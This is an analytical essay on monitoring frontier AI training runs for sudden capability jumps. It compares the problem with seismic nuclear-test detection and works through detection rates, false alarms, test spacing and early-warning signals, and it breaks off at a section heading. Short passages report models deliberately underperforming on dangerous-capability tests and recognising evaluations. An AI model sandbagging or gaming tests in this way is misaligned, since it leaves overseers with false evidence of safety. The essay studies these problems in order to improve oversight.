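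The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, which, like capability jumps, are rare and sudden. According to the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring*, the complete seismic network has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. The waves from an explosion reach stations around the world within a few seconds to about ten minutes.

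So few stations are enough because the signal travels well. Waves that pass through the Earth's interior weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American assessment of the monitoring system. That band covers 38% of the Earth's surface, so if the 50 primary stations were spread evenly, about 19 would lie within it for an explosion anywhere on Earth.

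One station is not enough for an event to count, because any single station picks up a great deal of unrelated shaking. In a reanalysis of old data, Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, set the detector at each station to allow one detection a minute, or 1,440 a day. Analysts identify real events among these detections by finding ones at several stations that fit a single place and time. The official bulletin lists an event only if at least three primary stations contributed to its location and the detections carry enough combined weight.

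A rule of this kind trades misses for false alarms. For example, four independent sensors might each detect half of real events and raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 94% | 18.5% |
| At least three of four | 31% | 0.05% |

The three-station rule works for earthquakes and explosions because many more than three stations can detect any sizeable event. But it also excludes some events. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025), in *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, compared the official bulletin with the longer list of events that expert analysts had reviewed. Over the previous five years, about 26.5% of the reviewed events had failed the bulletin's criteria, up from 4.5% in 2002. They proposed accepting two primary stations and a lower weight if the location is precise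 enough, which would add roughly 10–17% more events.

The network's sensitivity is expressed as the smallest explosion it would probably register. During the treaty negotiations, diplomats compared designs by imagining a 1-kiloton explosion, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*. The network now does better than that. In late 2007, with 38 primary stations sending data, it had a 90% chance of registering an event of magnitude 3.8 at three or more stations anywhere in the world. The National Research Council converted magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, with the formula

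m = A + log₁₀ Y

where A is 4.45 in rock that carries waves well and 4.05 in rock that carries them badly. Magnitude 3.8 therefore corresponds to 0.22 kilotons in the first kind of rock and 0.56 in the second. Completing the network to 50 stations would lower the magnitude by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean. In other words, a third more stations would make explosions 21–37% smaller detectable there.

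Moving stations closer improves detection far more than adding distant ones. The assessment gives a detection threshold of about 200 tons for worldwide monitoring, 20 tons for stations within 1,600 kilometres of places of interest, and 5 tons for instruments at the test site.

In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) put its current detection threshold at about 500 tonnes and said that the network had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The probability of detection falls gradually below that threshold. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, described the organisation as "way less confident" about smaller explosions, according to Rudaw, a news outlet.

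A network can register an event near the bottom of its range without being able to identify it. An American official claimed that China held a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had registered two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but said they were too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone. Similarly, an AI network might register a rise in a test score that is too small, or too poorly documented, for anyone to tell whether the model gained a new skill or the prompt changed. Designers could add a separate factor for identification to the product, or count a test as registering a gain only when the result is clear enough to interpret.

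### Why the comparison breaks down at the company's door

A capability jump produces no known signal that a distant sensor could detect, and even the cluster's own power trace looks much the same afterwards. The consequences may appear elsewhere, such as in a product launch or an attack, but too late for the network to give the early warning it was built to provide.

With a reach of zero, density stops mattering and the random-placement formula no longer helps. Coverage becomes a sum over sites:

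P(C) = Σ w_i · m_i

Here w_i is the probability that a jump, if one occurs, occurs at site i, and m_i is 1 if the network has an observer there and 0 if it doesn't. An additional observer at a developer adds only that developer's w_i, whereas an additional seismic station improves reception across a large part of the planet. Designers would start with the sites where w_i is largest, but even excellent monitoring of nine developers would not detect a jump at the tenth.

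Observers of a training run are also less independent of one another than seismic stations are. Three stations that detect the same explosion are usually in different countries, with different equipment and staff, while three observers of one training run have to work inside the same company, with the same checkpoints and often the same software. This probably makes common-cause failures more likely where the network most needs several observers.

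An outage at a single observer is also more serious in an AI network than in a seismic one. Under the specifications that Coyne and colleagues reproduce, a primary seismic station must deliver more than 98% of its data, and it also transmits the state of its clock and calibration and whether its vault is open. The data centre can therefore distinguish a quiet station from a broken one, and other stations can usually fill in. If a developer's only evaluator loses access for a month, the network has no coverage of that developer during that time. An AI network would need its own health reports, recording which checkpoints arrived, which tests ran and which failed, because a month without alarms could otherwise mean that no tests ran.

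Seismologists can also estimate a network's sensitivity from experience, because they record so many events. Kitov counted more than 5,000 officially listed events between 2003 and 2025 in one region of Central Asia. From records like these, analysts can work out how often each station registers an event in a given area. Even that region's catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 4.0. AI developers have no comparable supply of natural jumps. They also have no equivalent of magnitude, since the size of a capability gain depends on the test and the scoring rule.

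Stored data make up for some of this. Kitov reanalysed recordings from 21–23 June 2020 by comparing their signals with the waveforms of known past events, and found 30 candidate events in an area where the official bulletin had listed one. An analyst still needs to review the candidates, and their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. A developer that keeps its checkpoints could similarly run improved tests on old models to find out when a skill first appeared. The results would come too late for a warning that was due months earlier, but they would give the network some of the past cases it lacks.

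### How often an alarm would be right

Even a sensitive network raises mostly false alarms if jumps are rare enough. Suppose one jump occurs in every 200 run-months, where a run-month is one training run observed for one month. Suppose the network detects 90% of jumps and raises a false alarm in 1% of the run-months without one. In 20,000 run-months, it would detect 90 of the 100 jumps and raise 199 false alarms in the 19,900 run-months without a jump. About 31% of its alarms (90 of 289) would be true.

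The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(jump | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the share of run-months with a jump, d is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate. The proportion of true alarms responds very differently to the three numbers.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The network catches every jump | 33% |
| The network catches 30% of jumps | 13% |
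| One jump in 1,000 run-months | 8% |
| False alarms in 0.1% of run-months | 82% |

Once detection is good, reducing false alarms improves credibility far more than catching the last few jumps. A false-alarm rate of 1% per run-month is harder to achieve than it may appear, because a suite that tests 20 skills every week produces about 80 scores a month. If each score had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, more than half of uneventful run-months would contain at least one.

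Whether a 31% hit rate is acceptable depends on how people respond to an alarm. In this example, a network that followed ten runs at once would raise fewer than two alarms a year, about 1.2 of them false. If an alarm starts a few days of retesting, that is a small burden. If it automatically halts a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, developers will press for a higher threshold, and the network will then miss more jumps.

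Retesting makes it considerably more likely that a remaining alarm is true. If a second test confirms 90% of real jumps and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, 89% of the remaining alarms would be true, but overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%. The second test's errors must be independent of the first's. If leaked answers caused the original alarm and the retest uses the same questions, it will confirm the error.

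The seismic network has a similar burden. The National Research Council put the number of seismic events above magnitude 4.0 at about 21 a day worldwide, with roughly ten times as many for each one-point drop in magnitude. Lowering the threshold from 4.0 to 3.0 would leave analysts with about 210 events a day to explain, nearly all of them harmless. Detectors for radioactive gases can help, because nuclear explosions produce characteristic gases that earthquakes do not. But these detectors also have false alarms, since facilities such as reactors that make medical isotopes set off a few top-level detections each year.

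### What a quiet record allows one to conclude

The rate of one jump in 200 run-months is invented, and a developer that knows its 30 completed training runs contained no jump still can't estimate the real rate precisely. If each run has the same probability q of a jump, the chance of 30 runs without one is (1 − q)^30, which falls to 5% when q is 9.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer's record is compatible with a jump in almost one run in ten. If the rate were 9.5% per run, the next ten runs would have a 63% chance of containing at least one jump.

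After n runs without an event, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 such runs, which is a lot for models that each take months to train.

The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed every jump. If its network detects only 30% of jumps, as in the first invented example, the chance of 30 runs without a detection is (1 − 0.3q)^30, and the upper limit rises to nearly one run in three. A weak network raises few alarms whether or not jumps occur, so developers need an estimate of detection probability before they can learn anything from the absence of alarms.

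The CTBTO had the same difficulty with the claim about June 2020. It found no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question, and later analyses did not change that finding. This is strong evidence that no explosion well above 500 tonnes took place, but only weak evidence against a much smaller one, which the network might well have failed to identify.

The formula assumes the 30 runs are repeated draws from the same process, but each frontier AI run tends to use more computation, new data or a new training method. If those changes make jumps more likely, the true probability of a jump in the next run could exceed the upper limit calculated from earlier runs.

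## How often to test a model in training, and with what tests

Testers cannot detect a capability jump until they next test the model, and a test takes time to run and grade. A developer can calculate both delays from the testing schedule before training begins.

### The delay from periodic testing

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint every D days and needs L days to run and grade each test. If a jump is equally likely at any moment between two tests, the wait for the next test averages D/2 days and can be as long as D. Adding the time for grading gives

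mean delay = D/2 + L

longest delay = D + L

With tests every 30 days and 10 days to run and grade them, the mean delay is 25 days and the longest is 40. If a warning is useful only within W days of the jump, the next test has to start within W − L days. The chance of this is

P(in time) = (W − L) / D

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. For a deadline of 20 days the chance is 10/30, so the developer catches one jump in three in time.

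| Days between tests | Days to run and grade | Mean delay (days) | Longest delay (days) | Jumps caught within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 33% |
| 30 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 50% |
| 15 | 10 | 17.5 | 25 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 20.5 | 21 | 0% |

Cutting a day from grading time shortens the mean delay in detecting a jump by a full day, twice as much as cutting a day from the interval between tests. If grading takes all the time the deadline allows, even daily tests will give results too late.

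Irregular testing detects jumps later, on average, than evenly spaced testing with the same average interval. If the gaps between tests alternate between 10 and 50 days, the average gap is 30 days, but five in six jumps fall in a long gap. The mean wait from a jump to the next test is then about 22 days, compared with 15 days when tests are run every 30 days.

These figures hold only if the next test detects the jump. If each test detects it with probability s, independently of the others, the mean delay becomes D · (1/s − 1/2) + L. With monthly tests and s = 0.6, the mean delay is 45 days instead of 25. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a developer that repeats the same test with the same software will often miss the same jump again.

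### Spacing by time, compute or observed change

Testing at fixed calendar intervals is the easiest rule to check from outside. It limits the number of days between a capability jump and the next test, which is what people preparing a defence care about. It also catches gains that involve no training, such as those from better scaffolding. But the amount of training between tests depends on the size of the cluster, so thirty days on 100,000 chips is ten times as much training as thirty days on 10,000.

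Developers can instead test each time total training computation has grown by a fixed multiple. This fits how models improve, since each equal reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. But on a cluster running at a steady rate, the number of days between tests keeps growing. If a 90-day run has a test at every doubling and the last test falls on the final day, the previous test was on day 45. With a test at every fourfold increase, the last gap is more than 67 days.

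*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes running automatic tests at exponentially shorter intervals once a training run has passed 10^22 FLOP, and stopping the run automatically if the tests show a discontinuity. It also suggests trying any new algorithm or dataset on a small run first. Hillebrandt argues that developers can measure computation exactly but can't predict as well how much a better method will improve the model. If a model trained with 10^19 FLOP already beat the previous frontier model, its developer would know to expect a jump.

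The thresholds in this proposal are out of date. A run that performs 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days passes 10^22 after about four minutes. On day 30 it passes 10^26, the level above which Hillebrandt thought nobody should train. Frequent tests late in training still make sense if dangerous skills are rare in the training data, because rare skills arrive late under the quantisation model. But when grading takes ten days, testing every day instead of every ten days cuts the mean delay only from 15 days to 10.5.

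A third approach is for the developer to track an indicator that is quick to measure and run a full test when it departs from its trend. This concentrates testing where it is most likely to be needed, but it works only if the indicator reflects the change. Overall loss is a poor choice because a rare skill barely moves it and reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. A few questions on each dangerous skill would be better, but the developer has to think of the skill in advance.

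The three rules fail in different circumstances, so a sensible schedule combines them. For example, a developer could run a full test after 30 days, after a set increase in computation or after an alarm from the indicator, whichever comes first.

### The rules developers have published

Developers' early safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test a model. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency, so three times the computation with a method three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for them after a fourfold increase since the last full assessment, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation.

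A trigger of this kind does not detect gains that need little training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and sometimes without a major new training run. It planned more automated tests so it could test more often.

The rules in force in late 2026 focus more on reports and releases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research than any model it has analysed publicly. The policy's main rules no longer include an effective-compute interval for testing.

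The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the jump. With monthly tests and ten days of grading, Anthropic would reach its conclusion an average of 25 days after the jump, so the analysis could appear on day 55. A jump in a model still in training and not yet used internally wouldn't start the 30-day period.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) commits mainly to testing before deployment. It promises to run a set of scalable tests on each covered model. If a model reaches the warning level, experts and costlier outside tests then check whether it really has the dangerous capability. Risk assessment "may take place" during development, but OpenAI does not commit to any particular interval.

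OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, the company's highest, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI can apply that rule on time only if it tests during training. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it did this to study the model's behaviour and validate safeguards. Testing at smaller scale first could also reveal a capability jump before the large run reached it, provided the jump also occurs at the smaller scale.

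The Frontier Model Forum gives more detailed guidance on timing, though it describes practice in April 2025 and does not set a rule. Developers can wait until close to release to test for misuse by people with few resources, because such people need access to the model. Tests for autonomous action or deception belong earlier, since these abilities could cause trouble inside the company or make the assessment unreliable. Tests for skills that a sophisticated adversary could exploit by stealing the model during training also belong earlier.

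Some developers test only runs above a minimum number of FLOP, with exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Assessment teams also look for reasons to expect a jump, such as a major change in architecture or method. They then track scores on quick benchmarks, or perplexity on scientific text, and investigate departures from the historical pattern. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

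### What happens between checkpoints

Nobody has published a capability record from a frontier run that is detailed enough to show which spacing between tests works. The closest evidence comes from much smaller models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three language models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. Xu examined about ten checkpoints from each model, with each checkpoint trained on a multiple of the data used for the one before, and looked for induction heads, the components that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text.

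In each model, about two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were identifiable after 0.3% to 2% of training. That would be about six hours to two days into a 90-day run. A first test on day 30 would find the skill well established but would not show when the model acquired it.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the final circuits contained only three or four heads. Many of the early heads also dropped out later. Only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final circuit were in both, even though the model kept the skill throughout. Testing what a model can do is therefore safer than checking whether particular components remain.

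Xu also warns that widely spaced checkpoints can make separate changes look like one. Besides induction heads, the study tracked attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens of training, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In Pythia, induction heads and the first large group of sinks both appeared at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion, so nobody can tell from these data whether the two changes happened at the same time.

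Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. The share of OLMo's attention heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but these were 147 billion tokens apart, nearly 5% of the run. A steady rise over that interval would have produced the same two readings. The gap between the last two Pythia checkpoints, at 80 billion and 300 billion tokens, covered almost three-quarters of the run.

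Each model was trained only once, so another run might have produced different timings. Induction is also a much simpler skill than breaking into a computer system. Even so, separate changes can appear as one in any series of checkpoints.

Developers can partly make up for infrequent testing, at little expense, by saving checkpoints more often than they test them. If a developer saves a checkpoint every day and a monthly test reveals a jump, testers can try the checkpoint from the middle of the month, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five tests are enough to find the day of the jump, provided the model kept the skill after gaining it. This helps explain the jump but doesn't give earlier warning, because the search starts only after the monthly test.

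### The chance that a test registers the gain

A well-timed test can still miss a dangerous model. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It puts all dangerous capability on a single scale, y, with tests spread along it. The sensitivity r(u) describes how well the tests around level u detect that a model has reached that level.

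Take a narrow slice of the scale, of width du. The chance that a test in this slice registers the model is r(u) du, so the chance that none does is 1 − r(u) du. Multiplying these chances over every slice between a danger threshold y* and the model's true level y gives the probability that all the tests miss. The chance of detecting that the model has passed the threshold is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)

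where the integral runs from y* to y. If r is 0.5 per unit throughout, an overshoot of 1 unit is detected 39% of the time, one of 2 units 63% and one of 4 units 86%.

In this model, a large jump is easier to detect than a small one because it takes the AI past more tests. But a large jump gives the developer no period of mild danger in which to prepare. If capability instead rises gradually by 4 units, the developer has several chances to notice while the overshoot is still small.

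Repeating tests also adds little under the formula, because Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time. Only tests at levels the model has newly reached provide information. The first round of tests misses 14% of 4-unit jumps, and every later round would miss them too unless somebody wrote new tests or the model improved further.

For gradual growth, one can combine this with the delay formula. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit every 30 days, with monthly tests, ten days' grading and r = 0.5. On average, the model must pass the threshold by 1/r = 2 units before a test can detect it, which takes 60 days. Waiting for the next test adds 15 days and grading adds ten, for a total of 85. Testing twice as often would reduce the total to 77.5 days, while doubling the sensitivity instead would reduce it to 55.

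Sensitivity matters most just above the threshold. In a simulation by Bova and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, a test suite that was equally sensitive at every level missed the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. When they cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, the suite missed the crossing 40% of the time. When evaluators concentrated on the hardest tests, they lost track of the model's progress towards the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the model's current level and harder ones.

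The assumptions are strong, and the paper says they are unlikely to hold in practice. A single scale cannot represent an AI model that improves sharply at cyberattacks but not at biology, so each skill would need its own scale and its own r. The paper's model also leaves out false positives, although a real test suite that raised r by accepting weaker evidence would produce more of them.

The assumption that tests fail independently may be the most damaging. A 10% chance that all the tests fail for the same reason would cut the chance of detecting the 4-unit overshoot from 86% to 78%. Finally, nobody knows r for any real test suite. Published evaluations report success rates on tasks, which do not convert directly into a sensitivity at each level of danger. The formula is useful for comparing testing plans, but its output is not a reliable estimate of a developer's actual detection rate.

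### Saturated tests, weak elicitation and test recognition

A test is saturated when models already score so high that further improvement barely changes the score. In a common statistical model of testing, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. A gain in ability that raises the score on well-matched questions from 27% to 73% would then raise the score on much easier questions from 98.2% to only 99.8%. On a test of 200 of these easier questions, this major jump would appear only as about three fewer mistakes.

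METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows this happening with frontier models. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a later model could handle 60-hour tasks, METR could report with confidence only that its horizon was also above 16 hours.

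In Bova's formula, r is zero above the hardest test. If the threshold is at 5, the hardest test is at 6 and r is 0.5, the chance of detection cannot exceed 39%, however dangerous the model becomes. A monitor therefore has to prepare harder tests before they are needed. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use only indicators they do not expect the new model to saturate. Since a jump could take the model further than expected, developers also need tests for capabilities well beyond the forecast.

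Weak elicitation has a similar effect on the result, even when the questions are hard enough, because the testers fail to bring out the model's ability. According to Bova and colleagues, METR expected its results for OpenAI's o1 model to be underestimates, partly because METR had little time to improve the software through which the model worked. OpenAI treats the result of a single elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do.

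Briefly fine-tuning every checkpoint in the same way would make early results more informative and easier to compare. It would also add grading time, and a fixed recipe could still achieve less than a determined user would after months of work.

Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. Apollo Research reported in 2024 that some models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model does this consistently, daily testing produces the same misleading score each time. The effect may be worst for the most capable models, which would make tests less sensitive near the threshold. Testers can check whether a model refused a question or failed it, and compare its scores with its ordinary work, but a low score from a model that recognises tests is weak evidence of safety.

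### Cheap screens and full tests

Testing often with the best available methods would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations of complete attacks, in which people attempt the steps with and without a model's help, as extremely resource-intensive and possibly not worth running for every model. Pausing training during each test would cost even more. If a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 idle for a ten-day assessment costs $48 million. Training therefore usually continues during testing, and a 90-day run advances by about 11% over a ten-day assessment.

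Using a cheap screening test to decide when to run the full test provides most of the benefit of frequent testing at a fraction of the cost. In this example with invented costs, a full test costs 100 units, takes ten days and detects every jump. A screening test costs 2 units, takes one day and detects 80% of jumps. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of days without a jump, which leads to an unnecessary full test.

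| Plan for a 90-day run | Cost if no jump occurs | Jumps caught within 20 days | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 30 days | 300 | 33% | 25 |
| Full test every 5 days | 1,800 | 100% | 12.5 |
| Daily screen, full test after an alarm | 360 | 80% | 11.5, for jumps caught |
| Daily screen and full test every 30 days | 660 | 87% | 14.2 |

Screening alone costs little more than monthly full tests and catches more than twice as many jumps in time. But it never catches a fifth of them, assuming that a screen that misses a jump once will keep missing it. Adding the monthly tests costs another 300 units and eventually catches the jumps that screening misses, a third of them within 20 days. A full test every five days is the most reliable plan, but it costs nearly three times as much as the combination, and the developer would always have two assessments under way at once.

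The ranking depends mostly on how good the screen is. If the screen detected only 30% of jumps, the combined plan would catch 53% within 20 days, and the money might be better spent on more frequent full tests. A good screen would test each dangerous skill separately and give partial credit for individual steps. It should also include some general benchmarks, which the Frontier Model Forum says can detect jumps that specialised tests miss.

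Some evidence suggests that developers will devote computation to continuous checks when they think the danger is great enough. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that runs an automated check on every token a model generates and passes suspicious cases to more resource-intensive investigators. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. The system targets harmful behaviour, but it has the same structure as a capability screen that uses little computation, followed by a full test.

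## Signals inside the run that may precede a jump

A screening test can detect a skill only once the model has it. An internal training signal, computed from the model's losses or activations, might change earlier, while the connections behind the skill are still forming. The Pythia experiments give some reason to hope so, because the checkpoint before a jump already had much of what the new skill required. A developer could use such a signal to decide when to run a full test, and perhaps which skill to test.

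### Why some transitions give warning

Ecologists and climate scientists look for slower recovery from small disturbances as a sign that a system is close to a sudden change. Physicists call this critical slowing down. For example, a ball pushed from the bottom of a bowl rolls back quickly if the bowl is steep and slowly if it is shallow. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and random knocks carry it further from the centre.

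A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let x be the ball's distance from the centre. At each step the ball recovers a fraction k of that distance and receives a random knock with variance 1:

x_(t+1) = (1 − k) · x_t + knock

The variance of x then settles at 1 / (1 − (1 − k)²).

| Share of a disturbance corrected per step (k) | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
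| 0.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |

The recovery time and the variance grow without limit as k approaches zero. An observer who recorded x without pushing the ball would see the fluctuations grow well before the bowl became flat.

This happens near a second-order transition, in which a system changes continuously from one state to another and the bowl flattens on the way. A first-order transition involves two separate bowls. The empty bowl becomes the deeper one, and the system jumps to it. The bowl it leaves can stay steep throughout, so recovery times and fluctuations need not change beforehand. Some first-order transitions start from a small seed, as when water freezes around a tiny crystal, and an observer who detected the seed would still get a short warning.

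### How far the physics applies to neural networks

Hennick and Corlouer applied these ideas to training runs in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. *Early Warning Signals for Capabilities During Training*, a post explaining their preprint, describes the limits of the analogy. In physics, a quantity called the free energy determines the shape of the bowl, but in most cases it has no strict definition for a network in training. The post uses a rough version that combines the loss with a measure of how many nearby parameter settings give a similar loss.

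*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proved that the competition between prediction error and model complexity produces a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more than one. Frontier models have many layers, so if the result carried over to them, their transitions would be first-order, the kind that can come without warning. It may not carry over, because the proof concerns the balance between two terms in the loss, whereas a monitor follows one run through time.

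An abrupt rise in a score doesn't show whether the change inside the model was sudden or gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated patterns, and their combined contributions produced a sharp change in the model's behaviour. In such a case, measuring the right heads would have given a warning that the score did not.

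### The two-datapoint density matrix

Hennick and Corlouer's method uses the observation that a new skill helps with many inputs at once. Before the skill works, training may already be moving the parameters back and forth along a direction that affects the loss on all those inputs. These losses would then rise and fall together, even if the average loss had not yet dropped.

To measure this, the developer chooses a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set, and records the model's loss on each one at regular intervals. The method keeps only the latest measurements, in a window that slides forward as training continues. For each pair of inputs i and j, it computes the covariance

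C_ij = average over the window of (ℓ_i − mean ℓ_i) · (ℓ_j − mean ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i is the loss on input i. These numbers form the matrix in the method's name. Its eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_n, give the size of the fluctuations along n independent patterns of movement. Two summaries of the eigenvalues serve as signals:

spectral heat capacity = variance of λ_1, …, λ_n

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

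The spectral heat capacity rises when one shared pattern dominates. The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that matter.

With two inputs, A and B, and four measurements in a window, one can do the calculation by hand.

| Window | Losses on A | Losses on B | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.1, 2.1, 1.9, 1.9 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
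| In step | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.02, 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| In step, swings twice as large | 2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8 | 0.08, 0 | 0.0016 | 1 |

In the first window, every loss differs from its mean of 2.0 by 0.1, so each input has a variance of 0.01. The products of the paired deviations are +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, which sum to 0, so the covariance is 0. When two inputs have equal variance v and covariance c, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are v + c and v − c, so both are 0.01 here. In the second window, the covariance is 0.01, and the eigenvalues become 0.02 and 0. The mean loss is 2.0 in all three windows, so a chart of average loss would show no change.

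The example also shows that this signal can cause false alarms. Doubling the swings multiplies the spectral heat capacity by 16, so a change in the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) could set off an alarm even if the model had gained no new skill. Ordinary progress can also set one off. If both losses fell in equal steps from 2.2 to 1.8, the spectral heat capacity would be about 0.0005, five times its value in the second window. A monitor would have to remove the trend first or compare the signal with its usual level at that stage of training.

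The method takes little computation because the developer only has to run the model on the probe set. Running a model on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If each training step uses 30 million tokens and the developer probes one million tokens every ten steps, probing adds about 0.1% to the computation used for training.

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions. They tested the method on deep linear networks (simplified networks that theorists can analyse exactly), the formation of induction heads, grokking, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The post reports that the signal worked in basically all of these settings without tuning. It also reports that the signal preceded one kind of first-order transition in deep linear networks,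 when training finds a narrow valley in the loss and the losses begin to move together before the model has moved far along it.

The researchers already knew about all of these transitions and could reproduce them. The post gives no lead times or false-alarm rates and refers readers to the preprint for detailed results. "Worked" could therefore mean anything from a long, clear warning to a small rise just before the change, and a developer could not calculate a detection probability from the post.

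Choosing the probe set is the hardest part, as the post acknowledges. A transition that affects none of the chosen inputs does not show up in the matrix. If one input in 10,000 requires a certain skill, a random set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of including no input that requires it. The developer therefore has to include inputs for each dangerous skill it can think of. The leading eigenvectors show which inputs are moving together, so testers could use them after an alarm to decide which skill to examine.

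### An alarm with published error rates

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) describe a related method and report its false-alarm figures, which a monitoring network needs. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition, a standard grokking task, and at each step recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer on 100 fixed examples. They then fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changed over a short window. Their signal is the error of that fit, which grows when training stops following a steady course.

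The main alarm goes off when the error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. The researchers tested it and two alternatives on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs flagged, of 5 | Other runs flagged, of 12 | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
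| 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | not given |

A lead of 1,068 steps is long in runs of at most 6,000, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. The main alarm also went off in half of the runs without a jump. If only one run in 200 contained a jump, less than 1% of the alarms would be correct at these error rates.

On another group of runs with different random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught no grokking. A threshold that a developer had tuned on earlier runs could fail in the same way on the next one, and the lack of alarms would falsely reassure the developer.

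The study also reports a ranking score of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen grokking run had a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. This score looks much better than the results in the table because it doesn't depend on a threshold fixed in advance, which a live monitor needs.

Wang and colleagues also did something close to pushing the ball in the bowl. They disturbed the models with equal amounts of random noise at different points in training, and models deviated about three times as far when the signal was high as when it was low. This supports the idea that a network becomes fragile near a transition, at least in very small models and at the one weight-decay setting they tested. (Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training.)

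### Measures aimed at one skill

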